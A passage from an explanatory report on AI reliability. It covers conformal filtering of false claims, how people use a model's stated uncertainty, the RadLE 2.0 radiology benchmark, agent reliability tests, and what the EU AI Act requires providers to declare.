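More important for handovers, the 90% guarantee applies to all questions together, including those the system hands over. Suppose the system answers only the half of the questions that have a single option left, and every miss falls in that half. Then 20% of its answers are wrong, even though the guarantee holds. A company that wants to limit errors among accepted answers must set its threshold for that purpose.

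### Removing doubtful claims from text

A model writing a paragraph has no short list of options to choose from. One approach, described in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), is to sample several answers and keep enough of them to guarantee that at least one is probably correct. This suits tasks where the user can easily test each candidate, such as short programs, but five conflicting paragraphs are of little use to a patient. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses conformal thresholds both to choose which sampled answers to show and to decide whether to answer at all.

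Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single answer and remove its least certain claims. They had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into claims. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and counted how many contained it. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim that scored 3 is false. To remove it, the threshold for keeping a claim must be above 3, which also removes the claim that scored 1, even if that one is true.

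The researchers found this lowest safe threshold for each marked answer. One always exists, because an empty text counts as correct. They then used the ranking procedure described above to choose a single threshold for all new answers. GPT-4 merged the remaining claims into a shorter text. With an error target of 10%, at least 90% of these texts should contain no false claims.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims kept |
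|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | about 78% | about 93% | about three quarters |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about 90% |

In most biographies, the filter removed about half of the claims. In one about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it dropped his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the description of his career. The results are encouraging but rest on only 50 answers per task, which the researchers marked by hand.

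*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim independently. That works for a biography, but in a mathematical argument it may keep a true conclusion and remove the step that justified it.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) object that the filter removes too much to be useful. They tested it on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, the sampling-based score kept only 24% of the claims on average, and a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

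Their other remedy is to lower the guarantee when necessary. For each question, the method chooses the strongest guarantee that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it with the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers contained no unsupported claims.

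This method gives the user a calibrated probability, but a 63% guarantee allows an unsupported claim in more than a third of such answers. A clinic with a 98% threshold would have to hand them all over. The marking was also rough, because GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written some of the reference answers. A true claim that was missing from the reference answer would count as an error.

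In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on models that were given a relevant document. At high targets, the filter often removed most or all of the answer. Empty answers count as correct, which can make the filter look better than it is. If 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 90 of the 100 contain no false claims, then only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, contain no false claims.

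Larger models were not reliably better at scoring the claims. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved useful answers about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model. Small programs trained to detect whether a document supports a claim did as well or better with far less computation, so companies that have a trusted document to check against can use them to score claims. However, these programs also kept few true claims at high targets.

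### What an average guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee of 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose a tenth of a company's requests belong to a failure region where only 50% of the filtered answers are free of errors, and the rate elsewhere is 94.4%. The average is

$$0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0.944 \approx 0.90$$

so the guarantee holds, and nobody reading it would suspect that half the answers in the region contain an error.

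Cherian and colleagues found this kind of uneven reliability in biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles. When they used one threshold for everyone, the filter's reliability varied with the page views of the person's article, and it was lower for people the model had probably seen little about in training.

Earlier mathematical work, cited by Cherian and colleagues, shows that a 90% guarantee for every individual input is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. Some kinds of request may be so rare that the marked examples contain none. The examples then look the same whether the model always handles such requests correctly or always fails on them, so a procedure that has only the examples must treat the requests identically in both cases. To be safe in the worse case, it has to keep every possible answer or delete the entire text. Any new input could belong to such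 a rare kind, so a procedure that protected every input would nearly always give a useless result.

Guarantees for groups are a partial remedy. The aim is that, for every group $G$ on a list chosen in advance,

$$P(\text{no false claim remains} \mid \text{the request belongs to } G) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The simplest way to meet the target in every group is to set a separate threshold for each group from its own marked examples. Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible method that fits one threshold formula to all the groups at once and allows them to overlap. On the biographies, this method kept more claims about frequently viewed people and fewer about obscure ones, and the filter met its target regardless of how popular a page was. To get useful guarantees in this experiment, the researchers had to tolerate up to three false claims per biography.

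Group guarantees require enough marked examples in each group. With separate thresholds and a 2% error target, every group needs at least 49. Someone must also define the groups beforehand, in terms that a program can recognise from the request. A failure region that nobody has listed stays hidden in the average of a larger group, so group guarantees depend on the searches for failure regions described earlier.

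### When new requests differ from old ones

The guarantee also fails when new requests stop resembling the marked examples. In the example above, suppose the failure region grows from 10% to 30% of requests. The model and the threshold are unchanged, but the share of answers free of errors falls to

$$0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.7 \times 0.944 \approx 0.81$$

Chen and colleagues measured this effect by setting thresholds on GPT-4's claims and then using them to filter text from smaller open models. The share of texts without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell most on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods met the target with one model, while deleting many more true claims, but missed it with another. A company that replaces its model should therefore label new examples and set the threshold again.

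In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the filter fell well short of its target. Recalibrating the threshold on examples with at least as many false claims restored the guarantee, but far more of the answers came out empty. Even after recalibration, the score didn't separate the planted claims from the true ones.

Cherian and colleagues note that their method can stay valid under kinds of change the user specifies in advance. Unforeseen changes, such as customers starting to ask about a new product, remain a problem. The practical safeguard is to keep checking a random sample of recent answers and compare the error rate with the target.

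### How people use expressed uncertainty

A system that hands over a doubtful case, or shows its answer with a warning, relies on a person to respond sensibly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants never saw.

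| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at this task. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

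Participants trusted an answer less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these were no more accurate in these cases. People could recognise that the model was probably wrong but didn't know the right answer.

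Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found a similar result with medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They showed eight answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong, to 192 people without medical jobs. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the argument or each word. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

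| Uncertainty shown for | Correct decisions | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Marking individual words made them agree with the model more often, and marking each step made them check less, perhaps because the steps seemed to have been checked already. The researchers deliberately used ordinary confidence scores, which are often too high. The study is therefore evidence that adding such scores to an interface doesn't improve decisions, but a display of well-calibrated scores might do better.

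Conformal sets have shown some benefit. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people received sets of possible answers. They were more accurate when the size of the set varied with the model's uncertainty than when every set had the same size, even though both kinds had the same coverage guarantee. A long set shows the user that the model is uncertain and provides alternatives.

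The trial compared two kinds of set, so it doesn't show that sets work better than a plain probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't settle how a person should best use a conformal set. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses, with a 90% guarantee that the set contains the right one, doesn't know how likely each diagnosis is, so can't weigh the consequences of acting on the set.

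The benefit of a handover also depends on who receives it. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. If an error counts as a loss of 50 and the person's time as a loss of 1, handing a case to someone who is wrong 67% of the time has an expected loss of $1 + 0.67 \times 50 = 34.5$. The threshold for using the model's answer then drops from 98% to 31%, so an answer with a 39% chance of being right would be worth keeping unless a better-informed person were available.

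## How well failure is predicted in medicine and in autonomous agents

A hospital usually has a specialist who can take over a doubtful scan, so a model that reads only some scans could still be useful there if it hands over the ones it would likely misread. AI agents that issue refunds or edit files also need a way to flag likely mistakes, but the warning has to come before they act because their mistakes take effect immediately.

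### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) to compare general AI models with radiologists on difficult scans. The first version had 50 cases. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model had scored 51%, and averaged 57% over three further runs. With only 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 points, so Gemini's lead over the trainees was uncertain, but its improvement on GPT-5 was large.

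Suvrankar Datta, the radiologist who leads the project, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that the models also gave wrong diagnoses with great confidence, whereas an unsure doctor would ask a colleague or check a textbook. RadLE 2.0 therefore measures confidence too. Datta's staff profile at Ashoka University lists it as a technical report and leaderboard released in July 2026.

The new version gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. They rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0, for a guess, to 4. A right answer earns points in proportion to the stated confidence, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum score is 10 points per case, or 2,000 in total.

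Radiologists had a main score of 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy, but its main score must have been at least 230 points below theirs, since no model scored higher than Claude Fable 5. Most of that gap must come from differences in when Gemini 3 Pro and the radiologists were confident and when they abstained.

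The main score doesn't reward calibration, however. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and its stated confidence is worth $w$ points, the average score is

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,w = w\,(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half, and it then grows with $w$. The best strategy is to claim full confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong and to say "I don't know" to the rest. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that honestly reports middling confidence earns fewer points on average than one that claims certainty. The Brier score would instead favor the honest report.

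Very different behaviour can also produce the same score. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 138 right scores 760, as does one that gets 76 right with full confidence and answers "I don't know" to the other 124. The second model would be far safer in a clinic, though it would leave most of the cases to the radiologists.

The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often, so they must have answered many cases on which they were wrong more often than right. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence.

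### The handover index

RadLE 2.0 also has a Handover Readiness Index, which combines the reliability of the answers a system gives by itself, the share of cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Three hypothetical systems show why all of these matter. Each would get 120 of the 200 cases right if it had to answer all of them.

| System | Cases answered | Right answers given | Reliability | Share answered | Would-be errors handed over |
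|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 200 | 120 | 60% | 100% | 0 of 80 |
| Selective | 100 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 70 of 80 |
| Answers almost nothing | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 80 of 80 |

The selective system is the most useful of the three, but the systems' scores on an index depend on how it weights its parts. A plain average of the last three columns would give the systems 53, 76 and 68 points out of 100. The system that answers almost nothing would score close to the selective one, although it saves the radiologists hardly any work. A hospital should therefore look at the separate parts as well as the index.

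Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest handover index of the tested models, so a different model led on each of accuracy, the confidence-weighted score and handover. A hospital that wants a draft for every scan, which a radiologist then checks, has reason to choose by accuracy, while one that wants a system to handle easy scans on its own would care more about the reliability of the answers it doesn't hand over.

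Neither hospital can estimate its error rate from RadLE, because the benchmark's cases were chosen to be hard. Error rates on ordinary scans should be lower, and a model may be better or worse at predicting its own errors on them. Developers have also released newer models since July.

### Confidence in other medical tests

Earlier work on written questions found similar weaknesses. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical questions. The models often answered confidently even when the correct option was missing.

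Newer models' confidence can be quite informative. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tested open models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80. Even so, abstaining when least confident would have lowered the models' scores. A wrong answer loses a third of the points a right one earns, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, and even the models' least confident answers were right about a third of the time.

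The same confidence would have to clear a higher threshold in a clinic. RadLE 2.0 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the cost example in the previous section required 98%. Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would still have to withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%.

In the Spanish study, medical training improved calibration by lowering the model's confidence on all answers, but it didn't make the model better at recognising its errors, and it reduced accuracy. Lowering confidence can improve calibration in an overconfident model, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which answers to check. The study recommends testing both the general model and its medical version on the intended task and in the intended language.

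Stated confidence can also be too high on wrong answers to filter them out. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which examines why stated confidence fails as a way to decide which brain scans to hand over, cites audits of medical image models in which the average confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. At an average of 0.97, handing over every answer with a confidence of 0.80 or less would catch at most 15% of the errors. The paper also describes a comparison of nine ways to estimate confidence, across five models and three datasets. The methods differed most on high-confidence answers, which a doctor would be likely to act on.

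A single confidence may be too coarse for a long output. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence in a whole report or in each sentence. To check these confidences against doctors' judgement, three raters marked every sentence of 50 reports on a five-point scale. A report counted as acceptable only if most raters gave every sentence at least 4. This standard is strict, since a report of ten sentences, each with an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, has only about a 60% chance of being acceptable as a whole. Confidence in each sentence can direct the radiologist to the doubtful part of an otherwise good report.

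How the radiologist responds to the model still matters. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 *Radiology* study of chest imaging. Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions but more likely to accept its incorrect ones. Expert readers were less likely to be misled by the incorrect ones. The model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images in words, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in reading the image. A hospital might get more from a model by having a radiologist describe the findings first than by asking the model how sure it is.

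People who rely on AI may also become worse at the work it hands back. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. An observational study can't rule out other causes, but an estimate of the drawbacks of handing cases to doctors may become too optimistic if it uses their present error rate.

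### Testing agents for reliability

An agent can fail at any step of a task, and its final result may depend on software and databases that also fail. Rabanser and colleagues tested how 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic behaved under these conditions. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.
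- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details of the environment, such as the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

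To measure consistency, the researchers took the share of successful runs on each task, $\hat p_t$, and averaged over the $T$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well with failing tools but varied a lot in how well they handled reworded instructions.

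Recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones, Anthropic's especially, but discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench and not on GAIA.

### Choosing which actions to review

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 100 wrong, and the staff have time to check 200. If the agent's confidence scores are well calibrated, the company can use them to estimate that there will be about 100 errors, which helps it decide how many staff it needs. To find the errors, the staff need scores with good discrimination, meaning that wrong bookings tend to get lower scores than right ones. The table shows how many errors the staff would find on average by checking the 200 bookings with the lowest confidence, assuming that the scores of right and wrong bookings follow bell curves of equal width.

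| AUROC | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 58 |
| 0.85 | 66 | 34 |

Ranking by confidence alone is best only if all errors cost the same. When they don't, the staff should rank actions by expected loss, the chance of an error times its cost. The expected loss is $100 for a $2,000 refund at 95% confidence and $9 for a $30 refund at 70%. The staff should check the larger refund first, although the agent is more confident about it. This ranking needs calibrated probabilities as well as good discrimination, because an overconfident agent makes large refunds look safer than they are.

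The harm from failures varies widely. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the airline's rules. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can look good even when a system causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, when a refund would already have gone out. These ratings could help staff choose which completed tasks to audit, but not which actions to stop. Estimates made during the work aren't a proven substitute, since all the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study became more overconfident as they went on. A company can instead require approval for any large or irreversible action, however confident the agent is. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026),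 in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend enforcing such limits through permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive.

A second copy of the agent is a poor reviewer. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would let only 1% past both if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same errors.

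Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should be held to a higher standard of reliability. In their example, an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, but nobody can tell which one will go wrong. Such an agent may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if left to act alone.

### How firm the agent results are

The finding that discrimination improved on τ-bench is based on only 26 tasks. If an agent succeeds on 21 of them and fails on 5, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.24. Running each task five times narrows this somewhat, but less than using five times as many tasks would, because repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. GAIA has 165 tasks, and with 115 successes and 50 failures the margin would be about ±0.08. The lack of improvement on GAIA is therefore better supported than the improvement on τ-bench.

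Mistakes in the answer key can also make an agent look overconfident, because the test marks a correct, confident answer as wrong. Agents' calibration looked clearly better on the 26 checked tasks than on all 50. Anyone who measures overconfidence on an unchecked benchmark risks attributing the benchmark's errors to the model.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a different set could change the results. A language model judged the safety violations. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings people use. The tests of changed environments covered only some of the changes an agent might meet, and most agents did so well that the tests hardly distinguished between models.

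### Stating where a system should work

A company needs to define what a system should do, and under which conditions, before letting it act. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence collected under them. The definition should cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. In one of their examples, a system fails even though no single part seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

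Road-vehicle engineers describe operating conditions in an operational design domain, which SAE International's standard J3016 defines as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. A system might be designed only for motorways in dry daylight at speeds below 60 km/h. The standard ISO 34503 sets out how to describe such a domain in terms of scenery, environmental conditions, and moving elements such as other vehicles.

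The domain also determines when a car hands over control. Under J3016, a car with conditional automation prompts the driver to take over when it is about to leave its domain. A more highly automated car must be able to reach a safe state without the driver, for example by stopping at the roadside. Both need to detect the boundary in time, which is feasible when it is defined by conditions that sensors and maps can register, such as rain, speed and road type.

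Open-ended text has few properties of this kind. A company could say that its assistant handles questions about home insurance, but a customer may bring up a tax problem or a legal threat in the same message. Someone has to interpret the message to decide whether it is in scope, and if a language model does this, it can make mistakes too. Even within one topic, models can fail on an easy question after solving a hard one, or fail when a customer rewords a request they have handled before. Engineers can study how rain usually makes driving harder, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how hard a sentence is for a language model.

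An agent's domain must include more than its instructions. Pan and colleagues list the intended users, the expected mixture of inputs, the tools, likely changes in context and possible attacks. They warn that evidence may become invalid when the model, a prompt, a tool or a document collection changes. The organisation then has to retest whatever the change affects. Conformal guarantees are similarly limited because they hold only for cases that resemble the marked examples.

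Medicine is a more promising place to set a boundary because a hospital can specify adult chest X-rays from certain machines and a fixed list of findings to look for, and a program can check most of these conditions before the image reaches the model. The conditions may still leave out something that matters. Datta told ReachMD that a system trained on X-rays from northern India often missed very obvious fluid around the lungs in similar images from the south. This is an expert's account, not a published measurement, but if it is right, the conditions should include where the images came from.

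Datta also described systems that detect pneumonia reliably but often name the wrong bone when they report a fracture. A radiologist can use this failure region by checking the bone whenever the system reports a fracture. Leaderboards don't provide such information. In Datta's experience, a model ranked fourth or fifth may be the best one for hospitals in a particular region, so a hospital should run a local trial before signing a large contract.

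### What the EU AI Act asks providers to declare

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these ideas legal duties for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this.

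Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the accuracy a user can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights when used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Where appropriate, providers must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

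An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The table compares the duties with the evidence from the radiology and agent tests.

| Required information | RadLE 2.0 | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and how it was measured | Accuracy and a confidence-weighted score on 200 hard cases | Success rates on 165 general tasks and 26 airline tasks |
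| Circumstances that affect accuracy | A classification of errors, announced for a later paper | Rewording, failing tools and changed data formats |
| Circumstances that create risk | Confident wrong diagnoses on difficult scans | Wrong charges and refunds, among other broken rules |
| Consistency over the system's life | Results from July 2026, with new models to be added | Five runs of each task, but no test of one system as it changes |

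Both tests measure accuracy with a clear method, but on a benchmark rather than in the conditions where the system would be used. A provider could instead measure accuracy on a random sample of scans from the hospitals it plans to serve. For a chatbot, it could replay past conversations, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, and have experts mark the answers.

Articles 13 and 15 don't prescribe a measure of accuracy, and neither mentions calibration or discrimination. A provider might therefore declare an average accuracy of 95% without saying whether the system's confidence helps to identify the 5% of cases it gets wrong. A hospital that plans to hand over doubtful cases would need to ask for the error rate above its chosen confidence threshold and the share of cases above that threshold.

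The duty to describe circumstances of risk comes closer to requiring a description of failure regions. The agent study shows how a provider could test some of these regions, by changing one condition at a time and measuring how far accuracy falls. But a provider can describe only the weaknesses it knows or could foresee. If a model fails on a rare kind of scan that neither its developers nor its testers have thought of, the instructions can omit that weakness and still be complete as far as anyone knows.

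Some risky uses may fall outside these duties. Patients already upload their X-rays and MRI scans to general chatbots, but whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its provider's intended purpose. A provider that doesn't offer its chatbot for diagnosis may therefore not have to declare how accurately the chatbot reads these images.
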